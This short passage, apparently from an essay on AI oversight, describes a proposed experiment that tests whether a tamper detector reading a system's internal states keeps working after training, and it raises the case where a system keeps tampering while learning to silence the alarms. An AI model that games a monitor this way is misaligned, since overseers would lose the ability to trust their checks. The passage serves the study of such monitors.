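The assumption must also hold after training. Roger and colleagues propose giving a system an incentive to tamper, penalising it whenever the detector raises an alarm, and then checking what it actually did. If the tampering stopped and the system still did its task well, that would strongly support reading internal states. If the alarms stopped but the tampering continued, the detector would have become one more proxy that the system had learned to satisfy.
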